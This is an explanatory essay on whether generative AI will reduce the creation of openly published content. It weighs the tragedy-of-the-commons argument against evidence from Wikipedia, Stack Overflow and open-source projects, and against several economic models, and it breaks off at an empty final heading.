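# Will AI reduce public creation? The tragedy-of-the-commons argument and the historical record

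## Commons, public goods and the reasons people publish openly

Public content is writing, images, code and data that anyone can read or use without paying. It includes Wikipedia, which volunteers write, open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, and most blogs, forum answers and recipes on the web. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this material. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code on request, would not exist without it. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have argued that AI systems take from public content and give nothing back, so people will stop producing it. People had similar fears about the printing press, file sharing and search engines.

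People often call this argument the "tragedy of the commons", a phrase the American biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in a 1968 essay. Hardin was writing about resources such as pasture, which differ from text in some respects.

### Hardin's pasture

Suppose ten herders share a field and keep ten cows each. The field feeds a hundred cows well, and each cow gives $100 worth of milk a year. If one herder adds a cow, every cow gets slightly less grass and gives only $98 worth. The owner gains $98 from the new cow but loses $20 because the owner's other ten cows each give $2 less, and so ends the year $78 better off. The ten herders together gain the same $98 but lose $200 on the original hundred cows, which leaves them $102 worse off as a group.

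The other nine herders can do the same sum. If they all add a cow, and each new cow lowers every animal's yield by another $2, then 110 cows give $80 each and every herder earns $880 instead of $1,000. A herder who kept to ten cows while the others each added one would earn only $820, so the herds keep growing. At thirteen cows each, every herder earns $520, about half the original income, and a fourteenth cow would still bring its owner a small profit.

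Hardin put the herder's gain at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the damage at a fraction of −1, without using prices. In a later restatement, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he credited the reasoning to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist of the 1830s who wondered why cattle on common land were so stunted. Hardin's subject was population growth, and his remedies were government regulation or private property. Thirty years later, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that his biggest mistake was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He now held that a commons where everyone helps themselves was sure to end in ruin, but one with rules might work or fail.

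### Why text and code differ from grass

Grass is rivalrous, meaning that what one cow eats is unavailable to others, but a million people can read or copy a paragraph without diminishing it. In *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators* (2003), the legal scholar Carol Rose explains what this difference means for property law. Two practical arguments support private ownership of land. Ownership prevents overuse, and it encourages people to invest, because the owner collects the gains. For books, pictures and inventions, the case for ownership rests on the investment argument alone.

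Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep people out. An openly published article comes close to this. Public goods are prone to free riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to it. For example, a programmer might be able to write a small tool that would save a thousand people, including her, $50 worth of time each. Writing it would take $2,000 worth of her time. The users would gain $50,000 in total, but she would gain only $50, so she won't write it unless she has another reason to. The result is undersupply, which means that too little gets made because makers do not receive enough of the benefit.

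Overuse and undersupply call for different remedies. Herders would benefit from having fewer cows on the pasture, but halving the number of users would leave the programmer's return at $50 and halve the tool's value to everyone else. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, complain that economists lose this distinction by using Hardin's phrase as a synonym for free riding. They add that free riding on ideas is everywhere and often does good, since people build new work on old work they can use freely. They say one can argue that much or even most of humanity's intellectual stock came from open sharing, often without subsidy or copyright, but they give no figures to support this. They also accept that people who cannot recover their costs may invest too little.

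A reader who pays nothing therefore does no harm by reading. Reuse does harm when it reduces what a work's maker receives and the maker needed that return to continue. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes why AI makes the old worry more pressing, which is that taking information is free while providing it remains expensive, and the well-resourced users who benefit most from a shared library or dataset contribute least to its upkeep.

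### Volunteers' time and server capacity

Two parts of a digital commons can be used up, like the grass on a shared pasture. One is the time of the people who look after it. In open-source software, maintainers keep a project working, review changes and answer users. An hour they spend on a bad proposal is an hour they can't spend on anything else.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, argue that AI has set off a tragedy in Hardin's original sense in open-source software. A contributor can generate a change to a program in minutes and get credit for it, but an expert then has to check it. One team reported 30 proposed changes a day for six reviewers. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended cash rewards for reports of security flaws because plausible but unfounded AI-written reports were taking up their time.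 The burden has continued as AI has improved. By October curl's Daniel Stenberg reported that invented flaws had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, many of them hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, people running the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs.

It is harder to say how common this is. Baltes and colleagues draw part of their evidence from 1,154 online posts in threads where developers were already using the phrase "AI slop", so it over-represents people with a complaint. But other communities have acted on the same problem. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, and arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, has limited how often they may submit. AI also produces useful and even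 ground-breaking contributions, according to the same work. This kind of overuse is unusual because the strain on reviewers' time comes from people who contribute to the commons, not from those who only read.

Server capacity can also run short. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic came from crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically and in bulk. Downloads of its images and other media used 50 per cent more bandwidth than in January 2024. "Our content is free," the foundation wrote, "but our infrastructure is not." Noroozian and colleagues, who relay these figures, ask whether hosts of open content are in effect subsidising AI development. Money solves this shortage more easily than the shortage of reviewers, because a host can buy another server in a day, but training an experienced maintainer takes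 much longer.

### Commons that their users kept going

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying shared resources that, unlike Hardin's pasture, had not been ruined by overuse. She found many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had sustained by making their own rules, without selling the resource off or handing it to the state. She won the Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2009. Rose mentions the familiar case of the lobster grounds around Monhegan Island, which are small enough for a fishing community to hold in common.

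Hardin's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the herders never talk to one another. In laboratory versions of the pasture, people who decide alone and anonymously do take too much. When experimenters let them talk face to face between rounds, they came close to the level of harvesting that was best for the group, although standard game theory predicted that talk would make no difference. Frischmann and colleagues also point out that Hardin's field was open access rather than a commons, since it had no owner and no one was entitled to keep anybody out. A commons belongs to a community that sets the terms of use and can exclude outsiders.

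Ostrom drew up eight principles from what the lasting communities shared, but she did not claim that such communities always succeed. The principles include clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, monitoring, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. Baltes and colleagues adapt them to software. They suggest that a project could refuse to look at a bug report until the sender supplies a test that reproduces the bug, and could limit the number of open proposals from anyone who repeatedly breaks the rules. They ask projects to measure review effort before and after adopting these suggestions.

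Such rules work well for protecting volunteers' time, because a project can turn a contributor away, but they have much less effect on people who only copy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that graduated penalties are the weak point of knowledge commons, which have few sanctions short of social exclusion. A publisher who wants to stop copying altogether usually has to enclose formerly open content by putting it behind a paywall, a login, a technical block or a restrictive licence.

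### The comedy of the commons

Some shared resources improve as more people use them. Carol Rose called this "the comedy of the commons" in a 1986 essay, reprinted in her book *Property and Persuasion* (1994). She asked why judges in Britain and America, who generally favoured private property, let the public keep rights over certain roads, waterways and village greens. One of her examples is the custom that allowed some English villagers to hold dances on a landowner's field even if the landowner objected. Each extra dancer adds to the pleasure of the rest. The danger is that people "underinvest" in such activities, since few want to be the first to dance.

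Rose extends the argument to economics with the example of roads. More traffic means more congestion but also more trade, and a larger market lets everyone specialise. She argues that the gains from trade grow faster than the harm from crowding, and says much the same of telephone networks and of ideas, which lead to more ideas when people exchange them. She measures neither the gains nor the harm, and she grants that busy roads need traffic rules and upkeep. The programmer Eric Raymond later described open-source software as an "inverse commons" for similar reasons.

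Rose's mechanism requires users to give one another something, even if it is just their company. A Wikipedia reader who corrects a date contributes by taking part, as a dancer does by joining a dance. Someone who reads the same facts in a chatbot's reply may never learn that there is an article they could correct.

### What people get from publishing openly

People publish openly for other returns besides payment. If payment were the only reason to write, the programmer's $50 would be decisive, and there would be little public content.

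Money is one reason people publish openly. The owner of a recipe site gives the recipes away and sells advertising beside them. Attention can be a reward in itself, as for an amateur photographer who enjoys seeing how many people look at the pictures they post. Publishing can also build a lasting reputation. A developer's public record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may help them get a job. But money and reputation can attract poor work. Developers whom Baltes and colleagues studied blamed cash rewards and public contribution counts for part of the flood of AI-written submissions.

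Others publish because they have solved a problem of their own. A programmer fixes a bug in a free library that her company uses, then sends the fix to the maintainers so that the next version will include it and she won't have to repeat the work. Some people write out of enjoyment or duty. A birdwatcher may improve Wikipedia's article on warblers for the pleasure of getting it right, and a person who once got help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, may answer a stranger's question in return.

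A sense of duty to contribute may be more widespread than contribution figures suggest. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) finds that Stack Overflow users who had mainly consumed answers began to write more of them after ChatGPT's release. In the study's interpretation, many supposed free riders had always been willing to reciprocate but had lacked the means. The increase could also reflect people collecting the site's reputation points with less effort, so it is only suggestive evidence of duty.

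The rewards for publishing openly depend on different conditions. Advertising pays only if someone opens the page, and work builds its maker's reputation only if the maker's name stays attached to it. A programmer who fixes a software library benefits as soon as the code runs.

### How AI systems use public content

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one by gathering an enormous amount of text, much of it public, and adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit that text well. The finished model can answer questions without the original pages, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from them word for word.

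Many systems also use retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a stored index and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes a reply from them, often with links. An AI answer, whether in a chatbot or above search results, may draw on training, retrieval or both. Training happens long before anyone asks the question, but retrieval happens when the user might otherwise have visited the source, so it can either replace that visit or prompt it.

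### Separating the effect of AI from other changes

When contributions to a website fall after an AI product appears, the cause may be unrelated to AI. Researchers often account for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

Suppose a supermarket opens next door to a bakery, and the bakery's sales drop from 200 loaves a day to 150. Over the same weeks, a similar bakery across town with no new competitor drops from 200 to 180 because many customers are on holiday. The holidays presumably reduced the first bakery's sales by 20 loaves a day as well, which leaves 30 of the 50 lost loaves to attribute to the supermarket. This estimate assumes that both bakeries' sales would have fallen by the same amount if the supermarket hadn't opened. If roadworks had blocked the first bakery's street in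 the same month, the method would wrongly attribute their effect to the supermarket.

Economists have compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese question-and-answer sites, because ChatGPT was not officially or readily available in those countries. Noroozian and colleagues report that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites. The true effect would be larger than this estimate if programmers in Russia and China got round the restrictions, and smaller if an unrelated problem reduced activity only on Stack Overflow during those months.

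## The argument that AI will reduce public creation, premise by premise

The argument that AI will reduce public creation has five steps:

1. AI products draw on public work, and the companies behind them do not pay for it.
2. People who get what they want from an AI product visit, credit, hire or join the source less often.
3. Creators depend on those returns enough that some of them stop.
4. Nothing offsets the loss, neither cheaper creation nor newcomers, new income or other motives. Total creation, the amount of new work made by everyone together, therefore falls.
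5. AI itself needs a continuing supply of public work, so its makers lose too.

"Falls" here means falls below what people would have made without AI, so output could fall in this sense even while it grows.

The argument describes a tragedy of the commons only if the fifth step holds, which is that AI companies themselves need the public creation they are reducing. Hardin's herders ruin a pasture they need themselves. Without the fifth step, AI companies would just gain at other people's expense, like a factory that pollutes a river it never uses.

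AI companies might carry on even if they saw the danger. Suppose a programming forum costs $10 million a year to run, and its new answers are worth $3 million a year to each of ten AI companies. Together the companies would gain $20 million a year by paying for it. A company that paid the whole bill alone would lose $7 million a year, so each waits for the others.

### The paradox of reuse

The argument is older than ChatGPT. By 2015 Google was answering some searches with uncredited text from Wikipedia in a box above the results. In a talk that year, the researcher Dario Taraborelli described a "paradox of reuse" in which Wikipedia's content improved other products, and those products reduced the need to visit Wikipedia. Visits matter because some visitors become volunteers or donors. Search engines later added links back to Wikipedia, which eased the problem.

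Two days after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researcher Nick Vincent warned in *The Paradox of Reuse* that the problem would return in a more extreme form. Chatbots gave fewer links than search engines and drew on many more sites. Vincent described such systems as "machines drilling away at their own foundations". In his example, 100 people search for the answer to a programming question, and one of them goes on to contribute to Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. If all 100 ask a chatbot instead, Stack Exchange may gain no contributors.

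A few months later, Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, listed weaker incentives to contribute among seven risks of generative AI. They added that some people might keep creating but stop sharing their work, out of fear that AI would replace them or because they disliked getting no credit. They conceded that AI might help more people create things and might raise overall creative output.

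Others have since taken up the argument. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Noroozian and colleagues told AI developers that they too should worry about an undersupplied commons. Economists have built formal models of the problem. In *Market Design for AI*, one such study, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) conclude that strict property rights would also leave creators underpaid.

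### Unpaid use and lost visits

The plainest objection to the first premise is that some AI companies do pay. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are partners of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for corporate users, according to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. OpenAI reached an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024. But this money goes to the organisations that host the work, and Wikipedia's rules discourage paying people to edit. The payments would refute the premise only if they reached the people or communities who make the work and roughly matched what they lose.

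The second step has better evidence. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people who installed a browser extension in early 2026. The extension removed AI summaries from Google's results for some randomly chosen participants. Seeing a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5 per cent.

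Chatbots lead to even fewer visits. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the browsing records of American households and found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, against 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The comparison is rough, since many ChatGPT sessions are requests for things like a draft letter, which would not have led to a website visit anyway.

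However, AI does not seem to reduce readership of every source, and it may send readers to some. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) describes a comparison of Wikipedia's readership in six languages with access to ChatGPT and six without. Readership had not fallen in either group, though it grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that news publishers who blocked AI companies' crawlers lost traffic overall, which is hard to explain if AI only takes readers away. The reason for the loss is unclear, because AI products were sending publishers few visitors at the time.

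An experiment could refute the second step by showing that people who get AI answers visit, join and support sources as often as people who don't. Agarwal and Sen followed participants for two weeks, too short a time to learn whether fewer of them would eventually have become contributors.

### Why fewer visitors may not mean fewer creators

The third premise is that losing an audience means losing creators. Vincent cites a rough estimate from 2011 that 99.98 per cent of Wikipedia's readers never edit. At that rate, a site with a million readers has 200 editors. If half the readers leave and editors leave at the same rate, the site loses 100 editors. But it may lose almost none if the readers who leave only ever came to look up a fact, such as a date.

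Stack Overflow offers some support for this objection. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that, from 2020 to 2025, the decline in easy questions posted there was almost entirely in topics where the site already had plenty of material. Difficult questions increased. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, writes in Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love* that he is content for AI to answer the common questions, since the site's aim was that most programmers would never need to ask one.

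Easy questions may still matter to the people who answer hard ones. "The routine questions are what generates traffic," a researcher named Sharma says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. Someone who arrives with a beginner's problem may return years later as an expert. The premise would be wrong if sites that had lost much of their audience to AI kept receiving as many good contributions as before for several years.

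Authors who live by selling their work are more exposed, though not equally. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a case brought by thirteen authors in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge expected AI to hurt sales of typical romance and spy novels and lesser-known biographies. The judge was less sure about memoirs, because people read them for who wrote them. These were predictions, and the plaintiffs presented no evidence that Meta's models had reduced their sales by flooding the market.

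### What could offset the loss

The fourth step is the hardest to defend because it is true only if nothing offsets the loss. AI makes many kinds of work easier to produce, and people who could not write a program before can now publish one. Releases of new e-books have roughly tripled since generative AI arrived. Vincent and Pham (2026) suggest in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* that the effort people put into producing knowledge may even be increasing, because AI tools let them finish projects they could not have attempted before.

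A decline on one website does not prove that public creation has fallen overall, since its contributors may have gone elsewhere. To refute the fourth step, researchers would have to decide what counts as new work, add it up across all the places where people publish, and show that the total is at least as large as it would have been without AI.

There are at least four measures of total creation:

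- All new works include everything that anyone publishes, however they made it.
- Works people use are those that someone actually reads, watches, runs or builds on.
- Human-made works are those whose content comes mainly from a person.
- Openly available works are those that count as public content.

A work can be as large as a novel or as small as a forum answer. It isn't always clear whether a work counts as human-made, because a cook may invent a dish and ask a chatbot to write it up.

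Suppose the cooks of a small country publish 1,000 new recipes a year, 900 free to read and 100 in paid cookbooks. People cook 200 of them. Then a company starts a subscription app that adds 2,200 AI-generated recipes a year. Some cooks stop publishing and others start charging, so cooks now publish 800 recipes a year, 600 of them free. Subscribers like some of the app's recipes, and people now cook 250 of the year's new recipes.

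| Measure | Before the app | After the app |
|---|---:|---:|
| All new recipes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Recipes people cook | 200 | 250 |
| Human-made recipes | 1,000 | 800 |
| Openly available recipes | 900 | 600 |

The company can truthfully claim that creation has tripled, and the cooks can truthfully claim that it has fallen by a fifth.

Two American judges disagreed along similar lines. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, Judge Alsup compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also produce an "explosion of competing works". The judge in *Kadrey* rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless works with very little time or creativity. He saw copyright law as above all a way to preserve people's incentive to create. An explosion of AI-generated books would be a gain on the first measure but could still bring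 a loss on the third.

### Does AI need a continuing supply?

AI has so far kept improving as its public sources decline, although one might expect it to get worse if it depends on them. Vincent and Pham cite figures showing that Stack Overflow received about 78 per cent fewer questions in late 2025 than a year earlier. They worry that people will conclude from AI's continued improvement that public sources never mattered much, or no longer do.

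One reply is that models can keep learning grammar or medieval history from pages that people wrote years ago. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement that leaving Wikipedia out of training makes AI answers "significantly less accurate." That statement is about existing text and does not establish how much next year's edits are worth. But the research group Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032, as Fortune (2024) reported. After that, only new writing could add to the supply.

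A shortage should therefore appear first in subjects that keep changing. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three popular software libraries, comparing functions that had stayed the same with those that programmers had added, changed or removed. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions, and the gap was widest for the newest versions of the libraries. When given the relevant documentation, the models scored 10 to 20 points higher on choosing the right function.

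These results suggest that someone has to write down what has changed, but a library's maintainers can do that in the manual instead of volunteers doing it on a forum. The results also don't link the gap to the decline of public forums. The models tested had no tools, and an AI agent that can search the web may look up the manual if it notices that its knowledge is out of date.

Vincent and Pham give a different explanation for AI's progress. They separate the effort people put into producing knowledge from the share of the results that becomes public. A programmer who fixes a bug with an AI coding agent may leave a detailed record on the AI company's servers, where the company can use it for training. Suppose people double their output from 100 units to 200, but the public share drops from 80 to 30 per cent. Public output then falls from 80 units to 60, while private output rises from 20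 to 140. Models could improve a great deal by training on that private output.

Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". People still benefit from one another's work through AI products, which companies currently sell cheaply or give away, sometimes at a loss. But a company can raise its prices or withdraw the product, whereas anyone who has downloaded a public archive can keep it.

This revision weakens the fifth step for the largest AI companies, whose millions of users supply them with fresh material. A new competitor or a university laboratory lacks that supply, so losing public sources would hurt it much sooner. If Vincent and Pham are right, the result is closer to a transfer from the public to the leading companies than to Hardin's tragedy. The fifth step would fail altogether if models kept learning new subjects as well as they learned old ones, even as people published less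 about the new ones.

### Three arguments that are easily confused with this one

Many people object that using someone's work without paying is unfair, which can be true even if public creation never falls. A retired teacher who writes Wikipedia articles for pleasure may deserve something from the companies that profit from her articles, even if she would keep writing without it. The judge in *Kadrey* treated the two complaints separately. He held that the authors had no right to fees for licensing their books as training data, but called the claim that AI would flood the market "potentially winning".

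Another complaint is that AI takes creators' jobs, which Huang and Siddarth list as a separate risk. A company could train an image model only on photographs it had paid for and still put illustrators out of work, even as the number of new pictures rose. But job losses can also reduce public creation when paid work supports free work. An illustrator who posts drawings online to attract commissions, for example, might stop posting if the commissions stop.

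The third argument concerns "model collapse", the worry that models degrade when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They argue that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios, many of which assume that each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, but they take seriously the risk that models lose rare material.

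Collapse could happen even if people wrote as much as ever, if AI-generated text swamped theirs and developers failed to filter it out. If developers did keep it out of their training data, people could stop publishing without causing collapse. Dai and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people rely on models because they are good, people's own work grows more alike, and models trained on that work get worse even though its supply stays steady. They derive this from a mathematical model and have not measured it.

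## Economic models of when reuse lowers or raises creation

AI can take away a creator's audience, but it can also let people create with less time and money. Economists have built models to work out which effect is larger. These models can show how large each effect would have to be to outweigh the other and which assumptions a prediction depends on, but they can't show what has happened.

### An illustration with invented numbers

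Suppose that a person creates something if

m + a(1 − s + d) ≥ kc.

The left side is what the person gets from creating. The return that does not depend on an audience is m, such as enjoyment or the use of a tool the maker needed anyway. The return from the audience is a, such as advertising income or reputation. Substitution reduces the audience by a share s, because a reuse satisfies some people who then don't go to the source. Discovery increases it by a share d, because a reuse leads some people to a source they would not otherwise have found. On the right side, c is the cost of creating and k is the factor by which a new tool changes that cost, so k is 0.5 for a tool that halves it.

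Suppose 1,000 people have costs spread evenly from $0 to $100, with m at $10 and a at $50. Before AI, the 600 people with costs of $60 or less create. Then AI answers take away 40 per cent of each creator's original audience and discovery brings back 10 per cent, leaving 70 per cent. The return falls to 10 + 50 × 0.7 = $45, and only 450 people create. If AI also halves everyone's costs, a work that used to cost $90 now costs $45, and 900 people create.

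The break-even value of k is 45/60, or 0.75. Creation falls only if k stays above 0.75, meaning AI cuts creators' costs by less than a quarter.

The saving needed to offset a loss of audience depends on people's motives. If m were $50 and a were $10, the same loss of audience would lower the return from $60 to $57, and a saving of 5 per cent would make up for it. If the whole $60 came from the audience, creators would need to save 30 per cent. The number of creators who stop also depends on how their costs are spread. If all 600 original creators had costs between $46 and $60, losing $15 of return would stop them all.

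Digital music is a precedent for weighing lost revenue against lower production costs. In *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) point out that digital technology made music easy to pirate but also cheap to record. Bringing an album to market had once cost about a million dollars. The number of new songs, books and films rose sharply in the early 2000s.

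The illustration counts people who create but omits whether they publish openly and how much of the work they leave to AI. It also treats each person's decision separately, but creators compete for readers and build on one another's work.

### Software makers who depend on direct users

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) includes both of those connections. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI agent and letting the agent write it. The agent often uses ready-made open-source software packages, and the person may never learn which ones.

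In their model, a developer first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out modest and a few excellent. Once the developer knows the quality, they decide whether to release the package openly, which costs a further fixed sum for documentation and upkeep. They release it if the number of users times the reward per user covers that sum. The reward can be reputation, a job offer or a consulting contract. Better packages attract more users, but every new package takes some users from the others. Developers keep joining until they expect only to break even.

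AI makes existing software packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new software from them. But someone who uses a package through an AI agent doesn't read its documentation or visit its website, so its developer gets nothing from that person.

Koren and colleagues first model a short run in which developers use AI but their users still deal with packages directly. Development costs fall, the reward stays the same and more people build software. In the long run users switch to AI agents too, and the average reward per user falls in proportion. When 70 per cent of use goes through agents, that reward drops by 70 per cent, but development gets only about 12 per cent cheaper, which would make up for a drop of just 11 per cent.

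The following changes result from putting their preferred values into their formulas, with AI use at 70 per cent:

| | Users still deal with developers directly | Users go through AI agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Packages built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages released openly | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of released packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

Even in the favourable case, making development easier produces no additional open packages. More developers compete for the same users, so a package has to be better to be worth releasing. The extra projects stay unshared, so a count of all new works would rise while a count of openly available works would not.

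The long-run collapse depends on how much AI saves developers. Koren and colleagues base their estimate on experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26 to 56 per cent. They note that AI has improved greatly since then. The best model solved 2 per cent of real software problems on one test in 2024, and a newer one solved 74 per cent by early 2026. Still, by their formulas, AI would have to cut development costs by about 74 per cent to keep the number of people building software from falling after a 70 per cent loss of reward.

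They also hold the cost of releasing and maintaining a package constant, which is harder to defend because AI can write documentation as well as code. If that cost fell by 70 per cent along with the reward, developers would release as many packages as before. The cost could also rise, since maintainers such as curl's now spend much of their time on AI-assisted reports.

The model's most important assumption is that every reward comes from direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that, with 70 per cent of use going through agents, developers would keep joining at the old rate if at least 84 per cent of their rewards came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. They believe such funding falls well short of this in many projects. But the model leaves out programmers who fix a library because their own work depends on it. It also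 treats an application with a popular website the same as an obscure component that thousands of programs rely on, although the component had few direct visitors to lose.

### Web content that has to renew itself

Much of the web goes out of date, so it stays useful only if people keep replacing old pages. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, studies publishers who pay for this work with income from visits, which AI answers divert. If an AI company gives too little weight to how future content gets made, it sends too few readers to the sources. Content that is expensive to produce can then become "subcritical", meaning it no longer earns enough to fund its replacement.

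This can happen even if publishers are truthful, AI answers are accurate and users behave rationally, so more accurate AI would not solve the problem by itself. Chan adds that visits provide information about which sources are good. When that information becomes scarce, ordinary search gets worse, and more people turn to AI answers.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, examines a similar threshold numerically. In the model, an AI search engine keeps some share of the value of each page it draws on instead of passing visitors to the publisher. As that share rises, publishers earn less and produce less. They also shift towards material that dates quickly, such as live data, because lasting pages are the easiest for the engine to use. Beyond a certain point, the best publishers block the engine and rely on subscriptions or licences, which earn them more than they would earn weaker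 publishers.

In Peyronnet's numerical example, the body of pages open to the engine changes as follows:

| Share of value the engine keeps | Renewal rate | Rate of ageing | Long-run volume, as a share of the maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% | 13% | 0% |

The renewal rate is how fast new content arrives, relative to existing content, when the web is far from full. The threshold is about 74 per cent. Below it, the open web shrinks but survives, and the engine can reverse the damage by sending more visitors. If the engine stays above it, pages age faster than publishers replace them until no pages are left.

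An engine without rivals that planned for the long run would keep about 54 per cent. Two such engines would each keep 62 per cent and five would each keep 69 per cent because, as with the herders, each bears the whole loss from its own restraint but shares the benefit with the others. If the engines cared only about the quality of today's answers, once there were seven of them each would keep everything, and the open web would die out. Users would not stop them, since Peyronnet assumes that at any moment users prefer to get more from direct answers, although a share even lower than 54 per cent would serve them better in the long run.

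The zero in the table refers only to pages that the engine can read. Publishers who have left may still be writing as much as before for subscribers, so openly available work could vanish without a collapse in all new work. Peyronnet also assumes that a given income always pays for the same amount of content. If AI doubled that amount, the renewal rate in the last row would rise to 13.5 per cent, just above the rate of ageing, and the open web would survive at about 4 per cent of its maximum. The model leaves out volunteers, because it assumes that income from search visitors pays for all renewal.

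*The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents a model in which news also depends on visits. It concludes that without adequate regulation, the amount of truthful information may fall.

### When AI takes the easy questions

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) is more hopeful about sites that run on volunteers. He concludes that the answer to the title's question is "likely to be no". He bases his model on Stack Overflow and starts from the premise that volunteers often wait for someone else to answer.

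A contributor who sees an unanswered question would like somebody to answer it, and she gets an additional personal reward, such as reputation, if she does so herself. But answering takes effort. She can free ride by leaving the question to another contributor, who may answer it later. She then gets the benefit of the answer without the work, but has to wait for it.

Invented numbers can illustrate Gans's formula. Suppose an answer is worth $40 to a potential contributor, whoever writes it, and each round of delay takes a tenth off that value. If she answers, she also earns reputation worth $10, which just covers the basic effort of writing any answer. The cost of any extra effort depends on how hard she finds the question and is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. She will answer if this extra cost is below about $16, because at that point answering and waiting for someone else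 would each leave her with $24.

Now suppose AI answers every question with an extra cost below $10, instantly and for free. People post only the questions AI could not answer, so the next contributor is less likely to be able to answer them. The value of waiting falls to about $19, and the current contributor is now willing to answer questions with an extra cost of up to $21. People and AI together therefore answer all questions up to $21, compared with $16 for people alone. This is how AI can raise overall quality in Gans's model.

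However, the part that people cover has shrunk from a $16 range ($0 to $16) to an $11 range ($10 to $21). It would also shrink with other numbers, because she takes on harder questions only when others have become less likely to answer. Gans's gain is for human and AI answers combined, so it is compatible with a fall in human-made work.

His result also depends on contributors caring whether a stranger gets an answer. He assumes that the personal reward for answering is no greater than the basic effort, so without that concern nobody would write anything. A contributor who answers only to build a reputation doesn't hold back in the hope that someone else will answer, and she has no reason to take on harder questions when AI removes the easy ones.

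*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) also mentions a shift towards harder questions on Stack Overflow, which fits Gans's account. But the average difficulty would rise even if people stopped posting easy questions and changed nothing else. To test Gans's mechanism, researchers would need to see whether contributors became more willing to answer questions of the same difficulty.

Gans treats the AI's ability as fixed. If the AI can answer more questions than people would have attempted, human contributions may stop, and he counts this as a gain because more questions get answered. That is reasonable for a question about arithmetic, but less so for one about a software library that will change next year.

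*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models an AI that goes out of date and a forum that becomes less useful as people leave it. In its numerical example, a newly trained AI is three times as useful as a forum that everyone uses, but it loses half its usefulness each round. If the company never retrains the AI, users are better off for the first six rounds. After that, their total benefit is lower than it would have been without AI, because the AI is out of date and too few people are left on the forum.

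In the same example, which lasts twenty rounds, the company earns most by retraining six times, and users end up better off than without AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that with other parameter values, the most profitable schedule can leave users worse off. They name this result after Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Their model leaves out part of the danger because it assumes that retraining fully restores the AI's quality, even if hardly anyone has written on the forum since the last retraining.

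### Why the models disagree

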